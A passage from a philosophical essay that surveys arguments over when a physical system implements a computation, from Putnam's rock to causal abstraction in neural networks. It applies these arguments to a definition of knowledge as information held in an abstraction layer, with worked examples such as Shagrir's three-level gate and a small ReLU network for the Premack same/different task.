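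The requirement has less effect on Flint's definition than on theories of mind, however. A combinatorial automaton with one component is an ordinary finite-state automaton, so any layer that met the old condition meets the new one with a single part. Chalmers can ignore such cases because he starts from a particular automaton with many components and asks whether a system implements it, whereas Flint asks only whether the region has some layer that holds information about its surroundings. A footprint also meets the condition however many parts we divide it into, since each part stays as it is. We can use the new condition to test whether an object works something out by a specified method, but it does not stop stable marks from counting as knowledge.

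### What counts as a separate part

The reply to trivial implementation arguments depends almost entirely on the requirement that the parts be separate. *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (Sprevak 2012) shows this by encoding a list as a single number. In our example, we can write the state (x, y) as 2ˣ3ʸ, so that (0, 0) becomes 1, (1, 0) becomes 2, (0, 1) becomes 3 and (1, 1) becomes 6. The automaton now cycles through 3, 6 and 2, or stays at 1. It has the same states and transitions as before, but no visible components.

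Chalmers showed that his requirement would be equivalent to the old one if the components of the automaton's state didn't have to correspond to separate parts of the system. We could let "x = 1" mean any combination of clock reading and dial position that we map to the state (1, 0) or (1, 1), and define "y = 1" in the same way. The clock and dial would then implement the automaton, because both components would be read off the whole system. He therefore requires each component to correspond to its own region of space.

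Sprevak argues that a machine's components need not occupy separate regions. A machine could store two components in the same place as signals of different frequencies. Some early computers stored data as pulses that travelled through a tube of mercury, and told them apart by their timing. Shagrir mentions that Christopher Moore embedded a universal Turing machine in the motion of a single particle bouncing between mirrors. The binary digits of the particle's position serve as the tape, so the tape's squares do not occupy separate regions.

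Chalmers acknowledges this sort of problem for computers that move data around in memory. He suggests that such a computer implements a more complex automaton that keeps track of the locations, and that we can relate the two automata by mathematics alone. That seems adequate for memory, but handling signals that share a place at the same moment would require a looser notion of independence.

Sprevak also argues that separate regions are not sufficient. By Putnam's argument, each of several touching regions of a rock implements any automaton we like. If we treat the borders between regions as their inputs and outputs, and assign these as freely as we assign internal states, the regions together go through the joint transitions of any combinatorial automaton. Sprevak adds that it is not hard to make these transitions hold in cases that did not occur.

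That last step is doubtful. For the conditionals to hold in our example, whatever crosses into the first region must differ depending on whether y is 0 or 1. If the second region sends a signal that depends on y alone, it does have the two states we ascribe to it. If it sends its whole history and we have to work out y from that, we again have the records that double at every step.

Sprevak still thinks the demand for independent parts is basically right, and proposes to explain independence by what the parts represent. This would not help Flint, who wants to define something very close to representation and so cannot presuppose representation.

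Sprevak's remaining two challenges matter less for knowledge. One concerns generality. Chalmers claims that any computational formalism translates into a combinatorial automaton, and Sprevak replies that the translation may preserve the answers but not the method. A Turing machine keeps its data on the tape and its control states in the head, and the head has to move square by square to reach distant data. In a combinatorial automaton, the head and the tape are entries in one list, and any entry may depend directly on any other. We could add labels to mark the lost distinctions, but other kinds of computer would need different and incompatible labels. This is not a problem for Flint, because he is looking for a layer that holds information, not a faithful description of an algorithm.

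The other challenge concerns the mapping from physical states to mathematical ones. If the mapping depends on somebody's mind, then so does implementation. If it requires mathematical objects to exist, then implementation does too, and many philosophers deny that they exist. Sprevak considers the reply that measurement raises the same problem, and answers that being general doesn't make the problem go away. But a problem that measurement shares gives us no special reason to distrust digital layers.

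### Exchanging the senses and the limbs

In *Online Papers*, an annotated list of his work, Godfrey-Smith summarises a 2009 article in which he examines triviality arguments and adds a new one. These are arguments that a functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour. He thinks functionalists can resist them if they revise popular views about the autonomy of functional description.

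His new argument divides a creature into a control system and a transducer layer that connects the control system with the world. In a person, the transducers are the sense organs and muscles. Functionalists usually accept that these can change without affecting the mind, since a person with artificial eyes and limbs still has one. We could also connect some other complex system, such as a pail of water, to suitable transducers. One device would disturb the water in a different way for each thing the person might see. Another would read the state of the water and move a pair of arms as the person would have moved them. If we group the water's states by which of the person's states they stand in for, the water has the person's organisation. Since changing the transducers isn't supposed to matter, the water seems to have the right organisation even in an ordinary pail without these devices.

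The obvious reply is that the imaginary transducers produce the behaviour. A device that inspects the water's molecules and looks up which arm to move must already contain the person's whole behavioural repertoire, much as Chrisley's mapping for the steel ball contained the medical program. Godfrey-Smith stipulates that the new transducers must connect with the control system in the same general way as the old ones, and functionalists could add that the transducers must not determine the behaviour themselves. It is hard to say exactly how much processing a transducer may do, because even a retina processes what it receives.

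Godfrey-Smith thinks the problem extends to combinatorial automata if each value of a component may correspond to a long disjunction of physical states of the matching part of the system. Chalmers objected in correspondence that every physical state in such a disjunction must produce the right behaviour in combination with every physical state assigned to the other parts. Godfrey-Smith finds this requirement too strong because systems age, and we would not expect a person's visual system at five to work with their motor system at eighty.

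This seems a fair point, but a milder rule would answer it. We could require only that the parts work together in any states they could be in at the same moment. The two clocks would still fail, because covering all four joint states requires that at least one component be able to take either value at some moment, and the other clock would not respond to the difference. The two halves of a pail of water do respond to each other, however, so under the milder rule only the growth of the records would exclude them. According to Shagrir, Godfrey-Smith suggests requiring independent parts and also physical similarity among the states that we group together, which goes beyond the causal structure.

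### A wall that meets stricter standards

In *Do Walls Compute After All?*, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz doubts that matching physical states to abstract ones can ever define implementation, because a clever choice of physical states always produces a match. He directs his proof at the philosopher Jack Copeland's account, on which an object computes a function if its parts can be labelled so that a formal description of a machine and its algorithm is true of the object. To rule out Searle's wall, Copeland adds that the labels may not be made up after the event and that the labelled object must support the right counterfactual claims.

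Scheutz treats the wall's surface as where inputs arrive and its interior as where internal states occur. He divides time into intervals and labels the interior in each one with whatever state the automaton's rule prescribes next. He claims that this makes every ordinary open system a model of every finite-state automaton, even under Copeland's two extra conditions. His automata have states without components, so his proof does not address Chalmers's stronger requirement, although Scheutz believes that objections like Chalmers's miss the main point of Putnam's construction. He concludes that we still lack an adequate account of implementation, not that computational theories of mind are wrong.

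### One gate, two computations

Shagrir accepts that rocks do not implement complex combinatorial automata. His concern is that one object may implement several of them at once, and he shows this with an electronic gate that distinguishes three voltage levels: low (below 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (above 5). The gate's output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. What it computes depends on where we place the boundary between 0 and 1:

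| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

With the higher boundary, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. With the lower boundary, it computes OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1. Shagrir also describes a gate that computes AND under both boundaries. By alternating the two types, he builds a chain that computes AND four times under the higher boundary, and AND, OR, AND, OR under the lower one. He argues that the same method could produce an object that implements two different automata with any number of gates.

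None of the remedies so far excludes this. The transitions are reliable, the parts are separate, and each class is a continuous range of voltages, so there are no scattered disjunctions. Shagrir also considers Scheutz's later proposal that a system's "characteristic automaton", relative to a given grouping of its states, captures its whole causal structure. The three-level gate has a characteristic automaton with three values, but anything that implements it also implements AND and OR, so Scheutz's account allows all three automata. One could stipulate that only the characteristic automaton matters for the mind. Shagrir calls this ad hoc, because a person would then have no mind if some of their neurons turned out to have three stable levels instead of two.

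Chalmers sees no problem with an object implementing several automata. A computer can run two programs at once, and if each were sufficient for a mind, he would expect two minds. He suggests ascribing a mind to the pair of a system and an automaton, not to the system alone. Shagrir thinks that the possibility of two minds in one brain makes the computational theory less plausible.

Under Flint's definition, one object could therefore have two different bodies of knowledge. Suppose a memory cell with these three levels responds to a lamp in the next room, and all three levels are equally likely. The lamp is on in 10 per cent of cases where the cell is low, 20 per cent where it is middle and 90 per cent where it is high, or 40 per cent overall. The cell keeps its level, so any grouping of the levels gives a digital layer.

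Suppose that the cell is at the middle level. If only high counts as 1, its value is 0, and the probability that the lamp is on is 15 per cent, the average for low and middle. If middle and high both count as 1, its value is 1, and the probability is 55 per cent. The cell's condition is therefore evidence against the lamp being on in the first layer and evidence for it in the second.

Both layers are right, since each gives the correct average over the states it groups together. We could avoid the conflict by always using the most informative layer, which here keeps all three levels separate and gives 20 per cent. But in a deterministic system, that policy puts every physical state in its own class, which removes the difference between knowledge and mere traces. The alternative is to follow Chalmers and ascribe knowledge to the pair of an object and a layer. The question "Does this cell register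 that the lamp is probably on?" would then have no answer until somebody specified a layer.

### Counting the automata

One defence of strong conditionals is that, although an object implements many automata, these are a vanishingly small fraction of those it could implement if we were free to rearrange its causal structure.

This is easy to check for the four-state system from the opening section. There are 256 possible rules for an automaton with four named states, 27 for three states, four for two states and one for a single state, which makes 288. If its physical states were suitably rearranged, the system could implement any of them. Because it always cycles through 1, 2, 3 and 4, it implements only eight: six rules that put four named states in a ring, one in which two states alternate, and one with a single state. A ring of 100 physical states implements fewer than one in 10⁴⁴ of the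 possible 100-state automata.

On this defence, a claim about what a system computes can be informative even if the system implements several automata, because most such claims about the system would be false. This would not satisfy somebody who insists that an account of implementation should leave each system with exactly one automaton, or nearly one, since eight is already too many.

The fraction is so small mainly because nearly all the automata in the count are about as large as the system itself, so it does much less to rule out implementations of small automata. A ring of 12 physical states implements rings of one, two, three, four, six and 12 states, and a system with a dial and a clock that never repeats implements every automaton without inputs. A rock has vastly more physical states than any automaton anyone has written down.

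## Which ways of grouping physical states should count

Even if we require separate parts, as Chalmers does, a clock with a dial still has a layer for every rule that takes no inputs, and the stone tablet still seems to factorise its number. Both results rely on groupings that nobody would choose to understand the object. Many philosophers have therefore tried to say which groupings are legitimate, and a few have argued that we don't need to.

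### Natural and simple classes

The most direct rule counts a class of physical states as one computational state only if its members have something physical in common. A chip's "low" class meets this rule because all its members have a voltage below a threshold, but Putnam's classes do not, because they are only lists of states. *Implementation as Resemblance* (2020), which proposes its own account of implementation, names Scheutz, Godfrey-Smith and Tyler Millhouse among the philosophers who require the states in a mapping to be natural or simple.

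Chalmers doubted that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states. Millhouse replaces naturalness with a measurable criterion. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* (Schweizer 2019) describes this criterion as one of algorithmic simplicity, which allows an objective comparison between interpretations of the same system. The usual measure is the length of the shortest program for a task, which here is sorting physical states into classes. A program that sorts voltages needs one comparison, but one that sorts the rock's states as Putnam does needs either a list of the arrangements of the rock's atoms or enough data about the rock and its surroundings to calculate them.

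This measure also handles the total that an operating system moves around in memory, a case where naturalness seemed too strict. A short program can find the total by looking up its location in the operating system's table.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed number of bits, because a translator from one language to another has a fixed length. This difference hardly matters for long programs, but it could reverse the ranking of two short mappings. A more serious problem is that some of the worst groupings have very short descriptions. The rock that warms in the morning sun alternates between A and B if we sort its temperatures into even and odd degrees, a rule that takes only a few words to state. For the clock and dial, the instruction is "start from the state that goes with the dial's position, and apply the rule once for each tick since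 the start". The tablet's grouping needs only a factorising program, which might fill a page, and an instruction to run it for as many steps as the clock has ticked.

So a simplicity rule would remove the layers that match the rock to a record of the lamp, but not the layer in which the tablet factorises its number. It would not remove footprints either, since a footprint's shape is a natural physical property. It might also exclude too much. If a person's memory of a face depends on small changes in millions of neurons, the states that count as remembering it may have no short physical description, but the person still knows the face.

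### How much work the mapping does

The tablet's grouping is short to write down but slow to use. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a test for this sort of case in his 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. Suppose somebody claims that a waterfall plays chess. To get a move out of it, we would have to translate the board position into a starting state of the waterfall, let the water fall, and translate the final state into a move. The test is whether a chess program would gain anything from consulting the waterfall. Aaronson conjectures that for any program that consults it, another program plays equally well without it, using similar time and memory. If he is right, the waterfall contributes nothing to choosing the move, because the translation does all of that computation.

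Manheim (2024), in *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, points out that we can match step N of any program to the number N, so the list of whole numbers "implements" the program as well as Putnam's rock does. The numbers do no computing, and somebody has to run the program elsewhere to produce the matching. Manheim adds that matching every possible program would require solving the halting problem, the provably unsolvable problem of deciding in general whether a program ever stops. That seems mistaken, because we can find the state at step N by running the program for N steps, whether or not it would ever stop.

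A reader objected that the mapping is not part of the process. The reader pointed out that a bag of popcorn behaves the same whether or not anybody interprets it, and that nobody had to map a brain before it could be conscious. If the right computation is enough for consciousness, the reader argued, it should be enough in the popcorn too. This objection has some force for consciousness, but much less for knowledge as Flint understands it. Flint wants to know what information a system could act on, and a system can't act on information that somebody could extract only by redoing the whole computation.

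We can apply Aaronson's test to the two prime factors. Suppose finding them takes a month. Reading them from the memory of a laptop that has already found them takes a fraction of a second, so access to the laptop saves a month. Access to the tablet and its clock saves no time, because the reader learns only the product and still has to factorise it.

The same idea gives a rule for digital abstraction layers: it must take little computation to work out the class g(s) from the physical state s. In a chip, this takes one comparison per voltage at every tick. In the tablet's layer, the i-th tick takes i − 1 steps of the factorising program, so the work grows as the clock runs. A clock with the classes "odd" and "even" satisfies this rule, since it is easy to tell whether a number is odd. That seems right, because a clock's ticks do alternate.

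Complexity theory defines efficiency for problems of growing size, by how the number of steps increases with the length of the input, so the definition doesn't apply to a single finite object. Ordinary chess has fewer than 10⁵⁰ positions, so an imaginary table could list a good move for each one, and looking up a move would count as a constant-time task. To get a useful answer, we have to consider chess on larger and larger boards, and then say what the larger versions of this particular waterfall would be. Similarly, if the tablet has a million possible numbers and its clock has a thousand readings, a table with a billion entries can replace the factorising program. We therefore have to limit the size of the mapping as well as the reader's time, and no theorem fixes where the limit on size should be.

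In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) says that a system knows a domain if its description stays the same length while the number of independent correct outputs grows without limit, and merely memorises if its description grows with the number of outputs. A table for multiplying one-digit numbers has 100 entries of about seven bits each, or 700 bits. Choi estimates that long multiplication takes about 800 bits, including that table, so the table alone is shorter for one-digit numbers. For two-digit numbers, the full table takes about 70,000 bits, while the method still takes 800.

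A rock scores about zero because it hardly gives different outputs for different inputs. More surprisingly, the circuit that adds numbers in a processor computes without knowing, because adding longer numbers takes more gates. Choi treats unlimited growth as an idealisation, and suggests that in practice one question beyond a table's range would reveal that it is only a table. This works for skills such as multiplication, where there is always a harder question to ask. But much of what Flint cares about is single facts, such as which side of the container the ball is on, and these have no larger version to ask about.

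A reader of Manheim's post suggested a measure that does apply to single objects. It is the length of the shortest program that prints a record of a brain's activity when given a record of a sandstorm, divided by the length of the shortest program that prints it without the sandstorm record. If the ratio is close to 1, the sand contributes almost nothing. The measure ignores running time, so it fails for the tablet. A page of code can eventually print the two primes if it is given their product. Without the product, the program has to contain the primes, which may be much longer than a page if they are large. The ratio would then be close to zero, as if the tablet had done nearly all the computation.

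Despite these difficulties, a limit on computation improves Flint's definition more than a simplicity rule does. Suppose we count only the information that a reader of limited size could extract from the layer in limited time. The encrypted disk would then hold almost none. A computer that spends a month finding two primes would gain knowledge, whereas under the mutual information definition it gained none. But how much knowledge an object holds would then depend on the reader's limits. The tablet would hold the primes with a limit of two months but not with a limit of one second. Footprints would count as knowledge under any reasonable limit. Researchers who train probes to read neural networks face the same choice when they decide how powerful a probe may be.

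### Systems whose function is to compute

In Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, a physical system computes only if it is a mechanism with the function of handling certain states according to a rule. The rule depends on differences between the states and not on what they are made of, so voltages in a chip and holes in a punched card can both serve as the states. Ma and Kanai (2026) explain in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* that, in this account, the labels 0 and 1 are arbitrary but the classes of voltages they label are not, because the mechanism's own processing determines which voltages it treats alike.

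A rock, a wall and a pail of water have no such function, so the account excludes Putnam's, Searle's and Hinckfuss's examples regardless of the mapping. A kitchen timer with a dial does have a function, but that function is to keep time, not to factorise numbers.

A drawback is that we now have to explain what functions are. Philosophers usually explain them by a history of design or natural selection, or by what a part contributes to the goals of an organism. If functions depend on history, an exact copy of a laptop that came together by chance would compute nothing, even though it would behave like the original. Schweizer instead objects that mechanists wrongly treat a requirement of good scientific explanation as a condition for implementation itself.

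Functions would help Flint distinguish the alien artifact from an ordinary rock, since somebody made the artifact to carry information and nobody made the rock. But he does not allow a definition to start from agents or computers, so he would have to define functions in terms of physics, and a snapshot of the Game of Life contains no history to base them on. A definition that relied on functions might also miss the case he fears most, a network that models its own training even though nobody designed it to.

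In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Piccinini and Neal Anderson return to mappings and add physical conditions that make a mapping "robust". Their central condition is that the system's changing physical states carry exactly as much information about the unfolding computation as the computational states do.

This condition excludes the clock and dial. In the four-state automaton, C leads to D, and D leads to itself. With the dial in position 2, the second and third clock readings both count as D. One can tell from the second reading that the previous state was C, and from the third that it was D, but one can't tell which it was from D alone. The physical states therefore carry more information about the computation than the computational state does, so the mapping fails. The condition also rules out the layer that the data recorder shared with the model-building computer. The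 recorder's disk preserves every image, so one can work out from it how the model-builder would have reached its present state, which may not be possible from that state alone.

A laptop often overwrites its memory, so a cell that reads 0 usually does not reveal what it held before. This satisfies the condition only if we leave out the heat the laptop gives off, since in deterministic physics the laptop and the heat together still preserve the information about what the cell held. Someone therefore has to decide which physical states belong to the system.

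Taken alone, the condition also has a gap. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any program can be rewritten so that each of its states has only one possible predecessor. If the tablet's layer is based on a factorising program of this kind, each class determines the whole run, just as the physical state does, so the two carry equal information. Anderson and Piccinini have further conditions, so this is not a counterexample to their account as a whole, but it does mean that requiring equal information would not be enough to repair Flint's definition.

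### States that already mean something

Shagrir and Sprevak hold that computation requires representation, so a grouping counts only if its classes already represent something. On their view, a rock computes nothing because its states represent nothing. The proposal also settles what Shagrir's gate computes, which could be AND or OR depending on where we place the boundary between 0 and 1. The gate computes OR if the larger system uses the middle voltage to represent "true", and AND if the system uses it to represent "false".

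For Flint this is circular, because he hoped to use layers to explain how a physical object can be about something. He might avoid the circularity by defining representation independently of layers. If he defines it by correlation, as Dretske defines the information in a signal, then marks on a rock represent their causes and the filter no longer excludes those marks. If he defines it by how the rest of the system uses a state, then that use is what separates knowledge from mere traces, and the layer adds little. Ma and Kanai point out that content can depend on the outside world through causal relations or through an interpreter's decision. Flint can accept causal relations, but he already relies on them when he measures mutual information.

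Michael Rescorla has argued that physically identical machines can compute different things in communities that read numerals differently. Suppose a machine that finds greatest common divisors prints 4 when given 12 and 8. In a community that uses base 13, "12" means fifteen. The greatest common divisor of fifteen and eight is one, so the same machine gives a wrong answer there. The way a community reads numerals therefore affects what the machine computes, but not what it knows in Flint's sense, because mutual information does not depend on how the states encode a fact.

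Even so, Rescorla, in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, does not require content in every case. On his view, a system implements a model if the model accurately describes it, and scientists' use of the model determines what the description means. His example is a simple elevator with four buttons and four states, each state combining an open or closed door with one of two floors. A system implements this model only if it has a door, moves between two floors, and would respond to each button as the model prescribes, so a clock with a dial cannot implement it. But an automaton whose states are just "A" and "B" makes no such physical demands. Rescorla also treats implementation as a basic concept that we can clarify but not define in other terms, whereas Flint is looking for a definition.

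*Implementation as Resemblance* likewise puts physical detail into the computation. On this account, implementing a Turing machine means resembling it, for instance by having a tape and a head that reads and writes. The degree of resemblance is the number of shared features, minus the number that only the machine's design specifies, minus the number that only the physical system has. If a design specifies five features, and an object has four of them and two others, the score is 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. The paper leaves open how high the score must be. Flint's tester could not use this account, because he would need a list of designs to compare against and has no such information in advance.

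### Accepting every mapping

Schweizer keeps the simple mapping account and argues that it is harmless. He accepts that a bucket of water implements whatever architecture the human mind has, but the bucket would have a mind only if implementing the right architecture were enough for having one. Schweizer rejects that assumption, which Chalmers calls the computational sufficiency thesis. He points out that geologists have no neat sufficient condition for being a tectonic plate, and biologists have none for being a brain. Electrical engineers have never felt threatened by the simple mapping account.

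On this view, the project determines which mappings are worth using. A model of a drinks machine should take real coins and give out real cans, and its internal steps should follow the causal path from one to the other. A model of the brain should predict what people do and what their neurons will do next. A bucket of water does nothing that needs a cognitive explanation, so a mapping from the bucket to a mind is true but useless.

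Schweizer sets a demanding standard for useful models. Neuroscientists say that a part of the brain computes an integral when it turns signals about the eye's velocity into signals about its position. Schweizer objects that they do not specify the intermediate steps. Without those steps there is nothing to map, so the description does not satisfy even the simple mapping account.

On a related proposal, a system implements a computation only relative to a scheme for labelling its states. Gottlob Frege noted that we cannot ask for the number of a pile of playing cards without saying what to count, because the pile may be one pack or 52 cards. Counting is still not trivial, since only one answer is right once we specify cards or packs. Putnam's recipe likewise uses a different labelling for each automaton, so it does not show that a rock implements every automaton under a single labelling. Under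 a fixed scheme, we can discover that a circuit computes AND and not OR, or which route-finding method a robot follows. Putnam could reply that we still choose the scheme, but engineers and scientists usually have good reasons for their choices.

We can apply both ideas to knowledge. Following Schweizer, we would deny that holding information in a layer is enough for knowing something, so the rock's extra layers would not be a problem. But the definition would then no longer define knowledge, and we would still need to find what else knowledge requires. The other idea, relativity to a scheme, fits the earlier suggestion that we ascribe knowledge to an object together with a layer. An overseer who asks whether a network models its own training has a good reason to prefer some groupings over others, but what the network could do with the information does not depend on the overseer's question.

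### Distinctions that belong to the system

Two papers from 2026 aim to defend computational theories of consciousness against the charge that an observer makes up the computation. Both try to identify groupings that belong to the system itself. Ma and Kanai separate three choices that critics tend to treat as one: labels for states, a division of the system into variables, and a level of detail. Labels are arbitrary. We could read the same voltage trace as a Beethoven symphony or as stock prices without changing the circuit. But a division into variables can be wrong, because it can predict effects that do not appear when somebody intervenes on those variables. Ma and Kanai concede that a theorist has to choose the division. They claim only that, given a good division, the system's own dynamics can determine the level of detail.

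Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, give five conditions for a grouping to belong to the system:

1. Physical processes inside the system produce the transitions between classes.
2. Interventions change those transitions in a lawful way.
3. Renaming the variables leaves the structure unchanged.
4. What a class does in the system's dynamics defines it, and not an observer's interpretation.
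5. The present class, the input and the intervention together determine the next class.

The fifth is the layer condition with interventions added. In the earlier notation, it is

g(T(s, u, d)) = F(g(s), u, d),

where u is the input and d is the intervention.

Kanai and Ma argue that a fanciful mapping from a rock to a mind fails because the mapped states do not respond lawfully to interventions. This argument succeeds against Putnam's classes, since a disturbance such as a passing lorry would put the rock in a state outside them. They do not discuss the clock with a dial, which is a harder case. Real processes move the clock, and turning the dial changes the class in a predictable way, so the grouping seems to meet conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5. It meets condition 4 only if a clock reading that counts as D has that role in the system and not just in the theorem.

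Ma and Kanai require a system's variables to constrain one another, which excludes the system made up of a clock and a dial because the two do not. They also exclude a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes. The strip responds reliably to intervention, but at the relevant level of detail it has only one variable.

Their criterion would also solve Flint's problem with lasting marks, since the parts of a footprint persist without affecting each other. But it would also exclude archives and genomes, as would a ban on layers that just stay the same. Ma and Kanai also find that a standard transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots, has no organised activity that lasts from one session to the next. That may matter for consciousness, but it would be strange to say that the network loses all its knowledge between sessions when its stored weights have not changed.

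Kanai and Ma compare three machines that give the same outputs. Each has to follow a rule with two variables, in which the next x is the present y, and the next y is 1 if x and the input differ and 0 otherwise. One machine keeps x and y in two registers and overwrites them at every step. Another lays the steps out in a row, with a new pair of components for each step. The last is a table that lists the output for every sequence of inputs. To hold y at 1, we fix one component in the register machine, but a separate component for every step in the laid-out machine. The table may have no component that corresponds to y. Kanai and Ma conclude that the three machines have different internal structures.

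For Flint, the difference instead favors the laid-out machine. It never overwrites anything, so it keeps at least as much information about its inputs as the registers do, and usually more. Whether a variable persists in one place may matter for consciousness, but it is not obvious why it should matter for what the machine knows.

Their answer to Maudlin raises a similar problem. They exclude parts that are idle during the actual run, so Olympia's motionless copies of Klara do not count. But the working chain between the camera and the memory cell is also idle when the ball is on the left, and without that chain the cell's reading would carry no information, so a definition of knowledge cannot leave out idle parts of this kind.

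We still have to choose how detailed the grouping should be. One measure that Ma and Kanai mention is effective information, developed by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. We set the system to each of its states with equal probability and measure how many bits the state we set gives about the next one. For the ring of four physical states, this is two bits if every state has its own class, and one bit with the classes "odd" and "even". The most detailed grouping scores highest in any system where different states always lead to different states, but in such a system it also keeps every stray trace. Hoel's measure is more useful where noise or merging makes the detail unpredictable. In the three-bit region with one stable bit, a, it gives one bit both for all eight states and for the grouping by a alone, so we would need another reason to prefer the grouping by a.

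The table compares the six proposals on four objects. The entries for the clock with a dial assume that the clock never repeats a reading.

| Rule for groupings | Rock | Clock with a dial | Laptop | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural or simple classes | Loses Putnam's classes, keeps lasting marks | Keeps any layer with a short formula | Keeps its voltage layer | May lose memories spread over many neurons |
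| Cheap mapping | Loses Putnam's classes, keeps lasting marks | Loses layers that leave the work to the reader | Keeps its voltage layer, and gets credit for answers it has worked out | Keeps whatever a limited reader could extract |
| Function of computing | Has no layer | Has at most a timekeeping layer | Keeps the layer its designers intended | Keeps layers that serve its functions |
| Content first | Has no layer, unless marks have content | Has no layer, unless somebody uses it to represent something | Keeps layers whose states have content | Keeps layers whose states have content |
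| Every mapping allowed | Has every layer, none of them useful | Has every layer, few of them useful | Has every layer, and engineers have reason to use one | Has every layer, and neuroscientists look for the useful ones |
| The system's own distinctions | Loses Putnam's classes, and loses marks if variables must constrain one another | Loses its arbitrary layers only if variables must constrain one another | Keeps its working layer, but an archived disk loses its own | Keeps its layers, at a level of detail that is still in dispute |

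The rules that stop a rock's lasting marks from counting as knowledge rely on functions, content or mutual constraint. Each of these either assumes something Flint wanted to explain or excludes genomes and archives that he wanted to keep. A limit on how much computation the mapping can use needs no designer or interpreter and gives a system credit for working things out, but the marks would still count as knowledge. Flint could combine this limit with the requirement that small disturbances leave the class unchanged. Together they would rule out the tablet's false calculation and the finest grouping, while a clear footprint would still count as knowing who had walked by.

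## When a neural network implements an algorithm

Many of these rules depend on what a system would do if somebody changed part of it. Nobody can test this in a rock by moving its atoms to chosen positions, but researchers routinely run such tests on artificial neural networks. A network computes in layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, applies a fixed function to it and passes on the result, called the unit's activation. Researchers can read every activation exactly, overwrite any of them and let the rest of the computation run.

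*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) begins with a thought experiment in which scientists have the same access to brains that they have to artificial neural networks. Many theorists have argued that we would still be far from understanding thought, because good explanations of it describe computations rather than individual cells. We would also need to know what it takes for neural activity to implement a particular algorithm, which the paper explains in terms of causal models.

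### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a list of variables, each with a set of possible values and a rule for computing its value from those of other variables. The example in the 2025 paper is a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983 to test abstract thinking in animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation within each pair, "same" or "different", is the same for both pairs. For example, two diamonds are like two smiling faces because the objects in each pair match, while a diamond and a circle are like a smiling face and a frowning one because the objects in each pair differ. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at the task, but other primates and pigeons have not.

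The obvious algorithm, which the paper calls M, has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. It compares the members of each pair and then compares the results:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise

All three rules use the same operation, XNOR, which gives 1 when its two inputs agree.

An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. On the input 0000, B₁, B₂ and C are all 1. If we set B₂ to 0, C becomes 0, although A₃ and A₄ still match.

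In an interchange intervention, we run the model on one input, the source, and record the value of a variable. Then we run it on a second input, the base, with that variable set to the recorded value. With 0010 as the source and 0000 as the base, B₂ takes the value 0 from the source, and C is again 0. We can do the same in a network by copying the activations of some units from one run into another.

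Let L be a network and H an algorithm, both written as causal models. Let Run(L) be the values that all of L's variables take when it runs, and let Lᵢ be L after the intervention i. Two translations connect the models: τ turns the network's values into the algorithm's values, and ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The matching condition is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)) for every intervention i that ω translates.

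On the left side of the equation, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the algorithm and run the algorithm. If both procedures always give the same result, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The equation has the same form as the layer condition, with interventions added.

In the simplest case, each variable of the algorithm has its own set of network units, a rule maps the activations of those units to the variable's values, and we ignore any units left over. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, call this a constructive abstraction.

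### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a network that implements M in this simple way. Its units use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first layer has four units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

If the first pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If it does not, one of them is 1. The second layer is

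k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = h₁ + h₂, k₄ = h₃ + h₄,

and the output combines these four with the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

Y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄).

An output of 0 means that the pairs are alike, and a positive output means that they are not.

| Input | h₁ to h₄ | k₁ to k₄ | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | alike |
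| 0010 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | not alike |
| 1000 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | not alike |
| 1010 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | ReLU(−1.98) = 0 | alike |

The other 12 inputs add nothing new. Replacing 10 with 01 in a pair moves a 1 from one first-layer unit to its neighbour, which leaves the second layer unchanged, and 11 has the same effect as 00.

The minus signs in the last two weights are essential, because with +0.99 the input 1010 would give 1.98, which is wrong. Weights of zero would also work for inputs of 0 and 1, but the negative weights let the network handle other numbers. For example, if the first pair differs by 3 and the second by 1, then k₁ is 2, and without the last two weights the output would wrongly be positive. With them it is ReLU(2 − 3.96) = 0.

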